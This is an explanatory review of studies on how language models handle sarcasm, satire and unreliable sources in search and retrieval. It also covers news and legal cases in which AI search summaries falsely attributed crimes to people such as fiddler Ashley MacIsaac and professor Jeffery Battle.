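*Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) is more useful here because it separates deadpan sarcasm from other kinds. It sorts the sarcastic lines in a collection of 690 lines of television dialogue into seven types, such as polite, raging and self-deprecating, and defines deadpan sarcasm as sarcasm in a flat, emotionless tone. The researchers then asked five language models to label each line as one of the seven types or as "not sarcasm".

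With a plain prompt, three of the five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5) most often mislabelled deadpan lines as "not sarcastic". When Gao and colleagues told the models to reason step by step, this was the most common error for all five, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled only 33% of the deadpan lines correctly.

The wording of the step-by-step prompt probably explains some of this. It instructed the models to assume that a speaker was genuine unless there was strong evidence of sarcasm. It also instructed them to ask, "Could a sincere person say this the same way?" and to answer "not sarcasm" if so. A sincere person could nearly always say a deadpan joke the same way, so the prompt in effect turned the sincerity assumption into a rule that misses deadpan humour.

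People also found the deadpan lines hard. An additional annotator agreed with the official label on 55% of them, compared with 95% of the sincere lines. Everyone worked from transcripts, which leave out most of what makes a line sound deadpan on television.

The models also mistook sincere lines for deadpan ones. Under step-by-step prompting, this was the most common error on sincere lines for all five models. Gao and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked the models to compare the emotion of a line with the emotion of its situation. This prompt raised Claude's accuracy on deadpan lines from 33% to 50% but lowered its accuracy on sincere lines from 91% to 66%.

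That trade-off would suit a search engine badly, because serious pages far outnumber jokes. Suppose that 10 out of every 1,000 passages are deadpan jokes, a proportion invented for illustration. At the rates that Gao and colleagues measured, the emotion prompt would correctly label about five of the ten instead of three. It would also wrongly flag about 333 of the 990 sincere passages as some kind of sarcasm, up from about 87. Rates measured on sitcom scripts may not hold for web pages, and newer models may do much better, but false alarms are a problem for any detector when jokes are so rare.

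### Single sentences without a page

A harder test removes nearly all the context around a joke. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, October 2026) starts from 13,873 sentences taken from Romanian satirical and ordinary news sites. People had labelled each sentence separately, so the test doesn't assume that everything on a satirical site is a joke. Each model was given one sentence at a time, with names of people, places and organisations replaced by generic tags, and had to classify it as "satire" or "factual".

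Smădu and colleagues also "code-mixed" the sentences, replacing parts of them with English, German, French or Italian. They did this because many Romanians live abroad and mix Romanian with another language. Four automatic methods produced more than 600,000 variants. Experts checked a small sample and kept 391 of the more natural ones.

The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F-scores for satirical and factual sentences. Flipping a coin would score about 50% at best.

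| Model | Romanian only | Code-mixed | Code-mixed, checked by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.2% | 68.1% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuned | 78.3% | 77.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3% | 69.5% | 59.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.1% | 67.0% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 61.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 58.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | – | – | 55.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | – | 59.1% |

Without fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the task, none of these models does much better than 70% on any version. The newest and largest models do no better than the others. But their scores all come from the expert-checked sample, whose 391 variants are based on only 50 original sentences, so differences of a few points between them mean little. Fine-tuning helped considerably, but it also lets a model learn the habits of the outlets, so the scores without it are a better guide to how a model would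 do on unfamiliar sites.

These results suggest that separating a passage from its page makes satire much harder to recognise, even for a strong model. A single anonymised sentence comes without the outlet's name, the headline or the absurd details elsewhere in the article. Removing names also removes much of what conflicts with world knowledge. If the Port Ellery article had gone through the same process, a model might have seen only that a council will charge residents £12 a year to use benches that face the sea, which could plausibly be true.

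Unlike the benchmark's text, the passages that search systems receive usually run to several sentences, keep the names and stay in one language. Mixing languages hurt the better models least, with Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5 mini losing only about two points. The missing names and surrounding sentences could matter far more, but their effect is unknown because the benchmark has no version that restores them. The scores also don't estimate how often a search summary will repeat a joke.

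Many of the models mistook factual sentences for satire. Gemma 3 27B, an older model, mislabeled 76% of the factual sentences in plain Romanian, and 98% when a program had replaced random words with translations. Even GPT-5 mini mislabeled 26% to 30% of the factual sentences that mixed languages, depending on how the researchers had produced them. In *Sarc7*, by contrast, a prompt that told models to presume sincerity made them miss deadpan jokes. How a question is worded seems to strongly influence which mistake a model makes.

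### Explaining a joke after being told it is one

Recent models do far better when they are told in advance that a text is satirical. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) collected 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from the Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site, and asked models to identify the real event, person or phenomenon behind each article and explain the satire. The models received the headline and full text and could run up to four web searches.

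Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded both parts of each answer from 1 to 5. The four small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, scored poorly on identifying the target of the satire, averaging between 1.7 and 2.3. About half of their answers got the lowest mark. Gupta and colleagues found that the small models often presented an article's invented people and events as real.

One Onion headline was about a man who ran out of ice cream just as he was "Hitting His Stride". The joke is that the article describes overeating in the language of sport. When asked for the real phenomenon behind the article, a model answered that Billy Crenshaw, a local man in Clemson, South Carolina, was disappointed to have finished his ice cream. A search summary with this answer would match the article but would still be wrong, because Crenshaw doesn't exist.

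In another case, the Betoota Advocate invented a woman called Bianca Sutton, who looks up from her phone to announce that she will read 20 books this year. One answer described her as an influencer with more than 38,000 Instagram followers and a job in recruitment, and mentioned her LinkedIn profile. Gupta and colleagues treat this biography as fabricated, but the model could search the web, so it may also have picked up details about real people called Bianca Sutton. If so, it took a joke literally and then confused a fictional woman with real people who share her name.

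OpenAI's newer models made far fewer mistakes of this kind. On 100 Betoota articles, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 4.5 out of 5 for identifying the target and almost 5 for its explanations. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna averaged about 4.1 for the target and between 4.9 and 5 for its explanations. Both models mostly answered without searching, so they presumably recognised the Australian references from training or worked them out from the text. Gupta and colleagues did not test them on The Onion.

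The study mainly aimed to find a better prompt for small models. One prompt only asked for an explanation. Another drew on a literary theory of the unreliable narrator, one whose account readers shouldn't take at face value. It asked the model to describe the narrator, what the narrator presents as true, what the real author believes, and how the gap between them creates the satire. This second prompt improved explanations in 16 of 17 comparisons. A control prompt with the same four steps but none of the literary terms usually worked even better, so the steps seem to matter more than the theory.

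A higher explanation score did not always mean a better grasp of the facts. The answer that gave Bianca Sutton a career scored 5 out of 5 for its explanation, but its score for the target fell from 3 to 1. Another article joked that Canada was a struggling minnow at the Winter Olympics. One answer took this seriously and told an underdog story, yet still scored 4 out of 5 for explanation.

The grades call for some caution for the same reason. Gemini 3 Flash had no verified account of what each article was about, and it may have scored longer answers with the expected vocabulary too highly. As a check, three of the study's authors graded 50 answers from one small model. They agreed well with each other about the targets but poorly about the explanations, although their average scores for both rose and fell with Gemini's. The score of 4.5 for the target is therefore more reliable than the near-perfect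 score for explanation.

Gupta and colleagues also tried labelling each sentence of an article "real" or "exaggerated" before asking models to identify the target of the satire. This lowered the models' scores in 14 of 16 comparisons. A small model supplied the labels, so some were probably wrong, but the researchers think the label "exaggerated" also made models less likely to use a sentence even when it referred to a real event. Satire often mixes real and invented events in the same sentence, so ignoring exaggerated sentences can also remove facts.

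For search summaries, the more serious limitation is that every prompt revealed that the article was satire. It told the model that it was an expert in analysing satire and asked what the article was satirising, so the model never had to recognise satire unprompted. GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that a current model can have all the knowledge it needs to understand a Betoota article, but not that it would use this knowledge if the same article turned up among ten search results.

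*Sarc7* and the Romanian benchmark are only slightly closer to ordinary search, because their prompts also mention the possibility of sarcasm or satire. Someone who asks whether Port Ellery charges for benches gives no such hint, and the model is told to answer the question. A closer test would put joking passages among the sources for an ordinary question and check what the answer repeats. Researchers have studied sarcastic passages in question answering this way.

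## What happens when sarcastic passages are among the sources

In *Reading with Intent* (2024), Reichman, Talamadupula and colleagues asked language models ordinary factual questions and gave them retrieved passages, some of them sarcastic. The paper, an early version of *Emotional RAG LLMs*, is still the most direct experiment on how sarcastic sources affect an answer.

The questions, such as where the Great Lakes meet the ocean, came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. For each question, a retrieval program found the 200 best-matching Wikipedia passages, and the language model answered from the top ten.

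### Making Wikipedia sarcastic

Wikipedia contains very little sarcasm, so the researchers used another language model, Llama 3 70B, to add it to passages. For accurate passages, they asked the model for subtle sarcasm that didn't change the answer to the question. For false passages, the model first changed some facts, including the answer, while keeping the encyclopedic tone, and then rewrote the result sarcastically. For example, it might change the river that drains the Great Lakes from the Saint Lawrence to the Hudson, and then add mock excitement that rivers reach the sea.

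In real satire, the false claim is usually part of the joke, as in The Onion's advice to eat rocks. Here the sarcasm came after the error and was unrelated to it, so even a model that interpreted the sarcasm perfectly couldn't use it to identify which fact was wrong.

The researchers compared four conditions:

- **Neutral:** the original Wikipedia passages.
- **Accurate sarcasm:** sarcastic versions of all the passages, with the facts unchanged.
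- **False sarcasm, placed by hand:** a false sarcastic passage directly before each of the first two passages that contained the answer. Accurate sarcastic versions also replaced a fifth of the passages that didn't contain it.
- **False sarcasm, retrieved:** about a million false sarcastic passages added to a collection of 21 million, with a new search to choose the top ten.

The table gives each model's accuracy on neutral passages with a basic prompt that didn't mention tone, then the change in percentage points in each other condition. The numbers in most model names are sizes in billions of parameters.

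| Model | Accuracy on neutral passages | Change with accurate sarcasm | Change with false sarcasm placed by hand | Change with false sarcasm retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 7B | 45.6% | −0.2 | −4.2 | −4.0 |
| Llama2 70B | 50.9% | −2.0 | −5.9 | −4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.2% | +1.1 | −3.1 | −2.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 49.3% | +0.2 | −3.5 | −2.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 42.4% | +2.3 | −5.8 | −4.3 |
| Phi-3 Small | 46.5% | +0.4 | −5.4 | −3.7 |
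| Phi-3 Medium | 56.8% | −1.1 | −6.7 | −3.9 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 27.3% | +1.2 | −4.4 | −3.8 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 35.5% | +0.9 | −7.1 | −4.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 43.4% | +0.3 | −5.4 | −4.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 49.8% | −0.5 | −5.1 | −2.7 |
| Average | 44.9% | +0.2 | −5.2 | −3.7 |

Sarcastic passages that were factually accurate made almost no difference on average. The false passages placed by hand lowered every model's score, by between 3.1 points (Mistral 7B) and 7.1 points (Qwen2 1.5B). Larger models didn't reliably lose fewer points. Llama2 70B lost 5.9, while the smaller Llama2 model lost 4.2.

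The models in this condition lost five points even though the correct passage was right next to the false one. The loss may be larger when a search returns only satire, as it does for the Port Ellery bench charge.

The scoring also missed some errors. An answer counted as correct if it contained the official answer anywhere. When asked who did the music for the new Blade Runner film, Llama2 7B named the right two composers but also listed Vangelis and the New American Orchestra, and its answer was still marked correct. A model could therefore repeat a false claim beside the true one without losing credit. The scoring could also be too harsh. "Abraham Maslow" was marked wrong because the official answer was "Abraham Harold Maslow". Nobody counted how often the models repeated the planted falsehoods, the number that matters most for a search summary.

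### Tone or falsehood

Reichman and colleagues concluded that models often fail to treat sarcasm as a sign that a passage is inaccurate. That may well be true, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because it didn't test the same false passages in a neutral tone. Models that ignore sarcasm would do just as badly with neutral versions, while models that already use it as a warning, but not enough, would do worse. The drop from 44.9% to 39.7% is consistent with either explanation.

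Other researchers tested neutral falsehoods in a separate study, *MIRAGE (2026)*, which examines false passages in retrieval. The prompt used to generate those passages requires an encyclopedic tone and rules out satire. The results can't be compared directly with those for sarcastic passages, because a fair comparison needs the same questions, models and false claims in both tones.

In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 500 multiple-choice questions, each with a sentence asserting a particular wrong answer, and changed only the label in front of that sentence. GPT-5.5 chose the wrong answer 80.2% of the time when the label was "Reference:" and 11.4% of the time when it was "Example:". Without the misleading sentence, it answered 85.4% of the questions correctly, so the sentence often led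 it to choose a wrong answer to a question it could otherwise get right.

The gap was much smaller, 39.4% against 23.2%, when the false claim appeared in a short paragraph, which is closer to what a search system supplies. The study included no sarcasm, but it shows that a recent model can treat identical words very differently depending on how they are framed. Researchers could run the same test with a sarcastic and a neutral version of each claim.

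### Which passage comes first

The order of the passages affected accuracy, at least for Llama2 7B, the only model on which the researchers tested it. Accuracy was 41.4% when the false passage came before the correct one and 45.5% when it came after, which is about the same as with no sarcasm. The hand-placed results in the table all use the worse order.

Reichman and colleagues suggest that the model pays more attention to the first of two similar passages than to the second, which fits earlier work on how models use long inputs. If this holds for search summaries, a joke that ranks just above a serious page could do much more damage than one just below it.

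Adding sarcastic passages to the collection also made the search worse. Across the three retrieval programs the researchers tested, the share of questions with a correct passage in the top five results fell by about 4 to 6 percentage points. (They report an overall loss of 3% to 6%, though it was smaller further down the rankings.) Some of the wrong answers in the retrieved condition therefore probably came from missing a correct passage rather than relying on a false one.

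Sarcastic passages made up only 4.5% of the enlarged collection but 10% to 16% of the top results. The researchers had made them from passages that already ranked in the top 200 for some test question, so the sarcastic versions were bound to turn up more often than a random Wikipedia passage. A million neutral near-copies might have turned up just as often. The result confirms that a sarcastic tone doesn't keep a passage out of the top ten, but it doesn't show that retrieval programs prefer sarcasm.

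### Asking the model to consider intent

The simplest remedy was a prompt telling the model to consider the intent behind each passage. The researchers combined it with tags marking each passage as sarcastic or not. The tags came from RoBERTa, a small language model they had trained on sarcastic Reddit comments. In a separate run, they used the true labels to see how much a perfect classifier would help.

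The next table shows how the prompt and tags changed accuracy when the researchers placed false sarcasm by hand.

| Model | Basic prompt | Change with true labels | Change with classifier tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 7B | 41.4% | +4.1 | +6.8 |
| Llama2 70B | 45.0% | +1.6 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.1% | +2.5 | +1.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 45.8% | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 36.6% | +0.9 | +0.6 |
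| Phi-3 Small | 41.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 50.1% | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 22.9% | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 28.4% | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 38.0% | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2 72B | 44.7% | 0.0 | −0.1 |

Llama2 7B and Mistral 7B gained the most, and most of the others changed little. Reichman and colleagues report a 2.8% improvement for Llama2 70B, but that was with true labels. A real system would have to rely on a classifier's labels, and with those Llama2 70B did worse than with the basic prompt in all four conditions. On neutral passages, its score fell from 50.9% to 47.6%.

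Wrong tags can hardly explain this. The same model scored 52.0% on neutral passages with true labels, and the classifier mislabelled only 1.9% of neutral passages. If its errors were independent, about 17% of questions (1 − 0.981¹⁰) would have had at least one wrong tag among their ten passages. About a quarter of those questions would have had to go from right to wrong to produce the 4.4-point difference between the runs. Llama2 7B did better with the classifier's tags than with perfect ones. The two runs probably differed in some other way, perhaps in where the tags were placed.

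Tag position did matter in a separate test on Llama2 7B. When false sarcastic passages were placed by hand among the sources, moving the tag from before each passage to after it raised accuracy from 45.8% to 48.0%. With the tag in the same place, the model scored 48.9% on neutral passages. This is the paper's most encouraging result, but it comes from a single small model.

Otherwise, there is little evidence that the prompt helped models understand sarcasm in particular. Without tags, it raised Llama2 7B's accuracy by 4.4 points with hand-placed false sarcasm, but also by 3.6 points on neutral passages, which contained no sarcasm. Averaged over all the models, false sarcasm lowered accuracy by about five points under the basic prompt and by almost five with the intent prompt and perfect labels. The prompt seems mostly to have made some models read more carefully, or answer in a way that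 suited the scoring.

When the researchers asked for answers of one to three words and scored them more strictly, the intent prompt slightly lowered the average scores. They suggest that the models struggled to be brief and consider intent at once. Another possible explanation is that the prompt may have made the original answers longer, giving them more chances to contain the right name.

### Rewriting the joke as a plain statement

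The other remedy is to remove the sarcasm before the model answers. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) tested this in a follow-up with the same main title, *Reading with Intent*. They had five language models rewrite Wikipedia passages in 11 tones, including anger, envy and sarcasm, and used some of the results to train a Llama 3.1 model to convert text from one tone to another. This model rewrote the passages from the 2024 experiment in neutral prose. Four models answered the questions from the neutral versions, with the intent prompt and tags still in place.

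When the sarcastic passages were accurate, rewriting raised accuracy by 2.8 points on average. Most of the gain came from the two Llama2 models, which improved by 3.8 and 5.9 points, while the Qwen2 models improved by 1.2 and 0.2.

When the false passages were placed by hand, the average score hardly changed. The paper's text gives the change as −0.35 points, but the scores in its results table work out at +0.35. Individual models changed much more. Llama2 7B lost 3.1 points, while Llama2 70B gained 4.5, about half of which only made up for what it had lost with the classifier tags. When the search program chose the false passages, three of the four models did worse after rewriting.

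One of the researchers' own examples shows how rewriting can go wrong. A Reddit user wrote, "how dare you lie about Glorious Best Buy, that computer is only $1999.99", and the neutral version was "The price of the Glorious Best Buy computer is $1999.99." The rewrite kept the price but lost the commenter's point, presumably that the computer was far too expensive. The literal statement may at least be true here, but the same process would turn a joke recommendation into a sincere one, and no later step could recover the joke from the wording.

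Reichman and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting removes a signal that models occasionally use to judge whether a passage is trustworthy, but they found that losing it made no overall difference. Rewriting may have made true passages easier to read and false ones easier to believe, so that the two effects cancelled out. The experiment can't separate these effects because the researchers never rewrote neutral passages as a control. Llama2 7B scored 50.7% on the rewritten sarcastic passages and 49.0% on the Wikipedia originals, so rewriting seems to have helped it in some way besides removing sarcasm.

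The follow-up is also the closest available substitute for the missing condition, since it presents the false claims in both a sarcastic and a neutral tone. The similar averages suggest that false content, more than tone, caused most of the harm in the 2024 experiment. This evidence is weak because it comes from four models whose results moved in different directions.

### Human sarcasm and newer models

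The synthetic sarcasm was easy to spot. RoBERTa told sarcastic passages from sincere ones 96.9% of the time, compared with 66.9% on the Reddit collection it had trained on, and the researchers admit that some of the sarcasm was over the top. Real jokes are often deadpan, and deadpan sarcasm was much harder to spot in the detection tests. Neutral rewriting would not change the Port Ellery article, which already reads like a council notice.

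In a later paper, *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (Reichman, Avsian and colleagues, 2026), the same group took human-written passages from old books on Project Gutenberg and sorted them by tone. Llama 3.1 8B answered 48% of questions correctly on neutral passages and 39% on sarcastic ones. This gap is larger than in the synthetic test, but it is weak evidence for an effect of tone because the two groups contained different passages with different questions, and the neutral passages averaged 177 words against 51 for the sarcastic ones. The model scored only 36% on happy passages, so sarcasm wasn't especially difficult. The questions were also only about what a passage said, never about whether to believe it.

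Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, so its percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for current search products. Researchers have run related tests on newer models. *Phare (2025)* checks whether a model asked a serious question will repeat a satirical answer as fact. But it supplies no passages, so it tests what the model learned in training.

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) is a closer match, though it covers fiction and unreliable forums instead of sarcasm. Ahdritz and Kleiman used GPT-4o to write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various websites, and gave each document a matching web address. Every prompt included an instruction for the model being tested to discard untrustworthy sources. A story labelled as coming from fanfiction.net should have been easy to discard.

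When an encyclopedia, newspaper or Wikipedia article contradicted the fan fiction, OpenAI's o3 gave the reliable source's answer 92% to 97% of the time, compared with 72% to 76% for the older GPT-4o. But when the fan fiction was the only relevant source, o3 used its answer 99.8% of the time, even though the researchers had told it to abstain if it wasn't confident. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 71% of the time. Newer models may therefore be much better than Llama2 at choosing between a joke and a serious page, but still repeat the joke when a data void leaves them no other source.

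o3 did much worse at writing summaries than at choosing between two contradictory sources. When given one reliable document and one piece of fan fiction about different aspects of the same agency, crime or disaster, o3 included material from the fiction in 49% to 56% of its summaries, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 7% to 25%. The invented details could pass for extra information because nothing contradicted them.

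The models could identify unreliable sources. In one case, Gemini's written reasoning described fan fiction as "creative writing, not a factual source" that should be used with caution. Gemini then wrote that the agency may run a "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which existed only in the story. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that Gemini often identified a bad source early on, but that its writing gradually stopped reflecting the warning. Passing a satire detection test therefore doesn't ensure that a system will keep satire out of its answers.

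## Summaries that gave one person another's record

An accurate crime report can do more damage than a joke if a summary attaches it to the wrong person. This seems to have happened in December 2025 to Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, who became famous in the 1990s for mixing Celtic music with hip hop and punk.

### The fiddler and the other MacIsaac

MacIsaac was due to play on 19 December for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax. Its leaders cancelled the concert after reading a Google AI Overview that called him a sex offender. MacIsaac said the overview included claims that he had been convicted of sexual assault, internet luring and other offences and was on the national sex offender registry, according to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025).

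None of this was true. The only public record of MacIsaac in legal trouble is a cannabis possession case from more than twenty years ago, which ended in a discharge, according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). The newspaper reported that the overview had mixed his biography with that of another man with the same last name, who appears to live in a different province, Newfoundland and Labrador.

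The First Nation apologised and told MacIsaac he would be welcome to perform there in future. Its executive director called the episode "mistaken identity caused by an AI error". Godin writes in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler* that MacIsaac had offered to headline the concert, which was meant to support the community in a dispute with the provincial government. His offer gave the organisers good reason to think well of him, but they still believed the overview.

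A Google spokesperson told The Globe and Mail that overviews change often and that the company learns from problems, "like if our features misinterpret web content or miss some context". The statement didn't explain this error. Searches for MacIsaac's name alone soon stopped producing an AI biography. In December MacIsaac said Google had apologised, but in his later lawsuit he said it had neither contacted him nor apologised.

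MacIsaac found out about the overview only because the organisers told him. He wondered whether other promoters had read something similar and booked someone else without telling him. He also said he was afraid when he next went on stage because somebody in the audience might believe it.

In February 2026 he sued Google for $1.5 million in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice. rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026) reports that he argued AI Overviews were defectively designed and that Google "knew, or ought to have known" they could return false information. He also asked for punitive damages, arguing that Google shouldn't be less liable for its software than for a human spokesperson who made the same accusations. Google had not filed a response by May, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*.

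MacIsaac dropped the case with a notice of discontinuance filed on 29 July, before any court had tested his claims. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reported that the notice gave no details, as is standard, and that neither side answered questions about it. He may have settled, decided that the case would cost too much, or had some other reason.

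### Same name or same surname

Reports differ on how much of his name MacIsaac shared with the other man. Futurism, a technology news site, wrote that the two have "the same name", citing The Globe and Mail, which had written "the same last name". The Canadian Press also reported a shared last name, in December and May. Godin wrote of a person with a "similar name".

The claim that the two men shared a full name therefore looks like a copying error that dropped the word "last". Some doubt remains because none of these reports gives the other man's first name. But if both men were called Ashley MacIsaac, a reporter explaining the mix-up would very likely have said so.

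The likely cause of the error depends on whether the two men shared a full name or only a surname. If both were called Ashley MacIsaac, the system would have needed another detail, such as an age or a home town, to tell them apart. If only the surname matched, the first name would have been enough, as long as the system had it.

The model may not have had the first name, because a passage from the middle of a court report might refer to the person who pleaded guilty only as "MacIsaac". In that case, the fix would be to give the model more of the page. But the passage may have included the first name and the model may have failed to use it, in which case more text wouldn't help. The published evidence doesn't show which of these happened.

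Other details could have separated the two men. The fiddler was 50 and lived in Windsor, Ontario, and many web pages gave his occupation. Location was probably the least reliable clue, because a touring musician has ties to many towns. The fiddler grew up in Atlantic Canada, where the other man lives, and still performs there.

No report identifies the pages behind the overview, so it isn't known whether they contained these details. MacIsaac said he later learned that the false content came from online articles about the other man. Articles about a conviction normally give a first name, an age and a town, so the full pages probably had enough information to prevent the error.

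No report gives the organisers' search query either. If they searched for a criminal record, or the system did so in its own follow-up searches, MacIsaac's nearly clean past may have made the mix-up more likely. With almost nothing to find about the fiddler, the best match for "MacIsaac" and "convicted" would be a page about somebody else. This is a guess, but it suggests how a data void could form around a person with almost no criminal record.

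The best public evidence of a mix-up between the two men comes from another search. The Globe and Mail reported that a query with the fiddler's name and a town connected to the other MacIsaac had returned a summary with the words "convicted of sexual assault". The town suggests that the convictions were the other man's. But because the query combined one man's name with the other's town, it was likely to retrieve pages about both, so it doesn't show what a plain search for the fiddler would have retrieved.

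### Two men called Battle

More of the AI's wording is public in an earlier American case. Jeffery Battle, an Air Force veteran in Maryland, teaches part-time at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and calls himself "the Aerospace Professor". In 2023, while promoting his autobiography, he found that Microsoft's Bing search engine was describing him as a convicted terrorist.

The convicted man was Jeffrey Leon Battle, who belonged to a group from Portland, Oregon. Some of its members tried to reach Afghanistan to help the Taliban soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

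Browning (2026), in an article on "libel by chatbot" for the *Elon Law Review*, reproduces the summary as the professor quoted it in his complaint. Each statement in it was true of one of the men. It begins with the professor's company, military service, teaching post and degrees, then continues, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". The last sentence adds two years for refusing to testify before a grand jury.

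The two men read as one largely because of the word "However", as happened with "he" in the invented Fennimore example. The system used only the surname, which fits both men, and contrasted the prison sentence with a respectable career. That contrast makes sense only if one man had both, so it would have been out of place on a page about either Battle alone.

In a note quoted in *AI & Your Business* (2024), a briefing from the American law firm BCLP, Bing told readers that AI had written the summary from "multiple online sources" and pointed them to links for more information. A reader could easily take the mention of several sources as a sign of thorough research on one man.

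In this case, at least one linked page contained details that could have distinguished the men. Browning notes that the summary linked to a Wikipedia page about Jeffrey Leon Battle, who spells his first name differently and has a middle name. It isn't publicly known whether the passage given to the model included those details.

The spelling and the middle name, which Browning considers clear clues, are both easy to dismiss. People often misspell "Jeffery" as "Jeffrey", and search engines are built to tolerate such errors, so a search that finds the right Battle despite a typo can also bring in the wrong one. Two pages could still describe the same person if only one gives a middle name, since many people leave theirs out.

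Without early release, a sentence of eighteen years plus two for crimes committed after September 2001 would have kept a man in prison past 2021, leaving very little time for the professor's career. A system that compared dates as well as names would have had reason to suspect that these were two people, even without their home states or occupations.

According to the complaint, Battle reported the error through Bing's form, received a case number and exchanged emails with Bing's staff. The false text disappeared several times but returned with different links or beside different material about his book. If that account is right, Microsoft was probably removing individual results without fixing whatever made the system treat the two men as one.

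Battle sued without a lawyer in July 2023 and asked for $25 million. Microsoft answered that he had agreed to its terms of service, which require disputes to go to private arbitration. On 23 October 2024, Judge Lydia Kay Griggsby ruled for Microsoft on this point and put the lawsuit on hold.

The US District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) is almost entirely about Battle's contract with Microsoft. Battle opened a Microsoft account in 2003, kept using it, and accepted later versions of the terms, whose arbitration clause covers nearly any claim about Bing. The judge did not need to decide whether the summary was defamatory or how Bing had produced it. In early 2026, Browning described the case as still in arbitration.

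### Accusations without a namesake

Lawyers have begun to distinguish cases like Battle's from pure invention. BCLP and Browning both call his case "libel by juxtaposition", a legal term for a false merge, in which a system combines true information about two people so that it seems to be about one. They contrast it with "libel by hallucination", in which the statement is simply untrue.

A practical way to tell them apart is to check whether the accusation is true of someone else. No such person seems to exist in the case of Mark Walters, an American radio host. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun-rights group, and it replied that the group was suing Walters for embezzling its money. Walters had no part in the suit, which wasn't about embezzlement.

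In a 2025 lawsuit, the American activist Robby Starbuck alleged that Meta's chatbot had falsely placed him at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021, when he was at home in Tennessee. This claim also appears to have been invented rather than the result of a mix-up, since Browning mentions no other Starbuck who was there.

ChatGPT made a different mistake about the Australian mayor Brian Hood. It said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was in fact the whistleblower who had exposed the scandal. It had the right man and the right scandal but the wrong role, so a middle name or a date of birth would not have prevented the error.

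AI summaries have attributed some companies' troubles to other companies with no apparent shared name. Wolf River Electric, a solar firm in Minnesota, sued Google because its AI had named the firm as a defendant in a case that the state's attorney general had brought against other solar companies. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes a German dispute in which an AI Overview linked a group of publishers to a warning notice about a different company.

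Browning counts the Wolf River case as hallucination, but the lawsuit existed, and the error could equally be a false merge based on a shared trade. The Minnesota and German cases suggest that a system can attach a record to the wrong party even when the two parties don't share a name. So although the shared surname is the most likely explanation for the error in MacIsaac's overview, it may not have been the only cause.

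Gizmodo's *Prominent Canadian Musician Says Gig Was Cancelled After Google AI Overview* called the MacIsaac error an "apparent AI hallucination". That is probably wrong in the narrow sense of the word, because the convictions seem to have been real but someone else's. Google's system may still have invented part of the text. In December, MacIsaac's list of the false convictions included attempting to assault a minor, while news reports of his lawsuit mention assault causing bodily harm. The overview may have changed between searches, or the reports may have summarised it differently. Only comparing the overview with the articles behind it could show whether Google's system added anything.

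### What a lawsuit can establish

The documents that start a lawsuit contain one side's allegations. They can still be decent evidence of what a summary said, especially when they quote it in full or include screenshots. They are much weaker evidence of why the system produced it, because the person suing sees only the finished text and its links.

The passages that the model received would be far more informative. A plaintiff might obtain them during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to hand over evidence, but they didn't become public in either namesake case. As far as the reports show, MacIsaac ended his claim before Google had answered it in court, and Battle's dispute moved to arbitration. A discontinued claim doesn't establish what caused the error, and it isn't an admission that the claim was false.

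Even a completed court case may not explain an error. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in the Walters case. It reasoned that the journalist could not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's repeated warnings. It also found that Walters, a public figure, had not shown that OpenAI acted with malice, and noted that he admitted he had suffered no damages. Neither the ruling nor OpenAI's description of the output as "obviously erroneous" explains why ChatGPT named Walters, which the court did not need to determine.

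The ruling is also a poor guide to how a case about people who share a name would end. The journalist who asked about Walters checked the story and found it false, but the organisers who read about MacIsaac believed it and cancelled his concert. Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction, while Battle says he repeatedly asked Microsoft for one.

A similar mix-up by an American newspaper did lead to a verdict. Browning recounts that the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* reported the indictment of a lawyer called Eugene Fitzhugh but printed a photograph of J. Michael Fitzhugh, another lawyer in the state. J. Michael Fitzhugh sued, and in 1997 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a verdict in his favour because the newspaper had been negligent.

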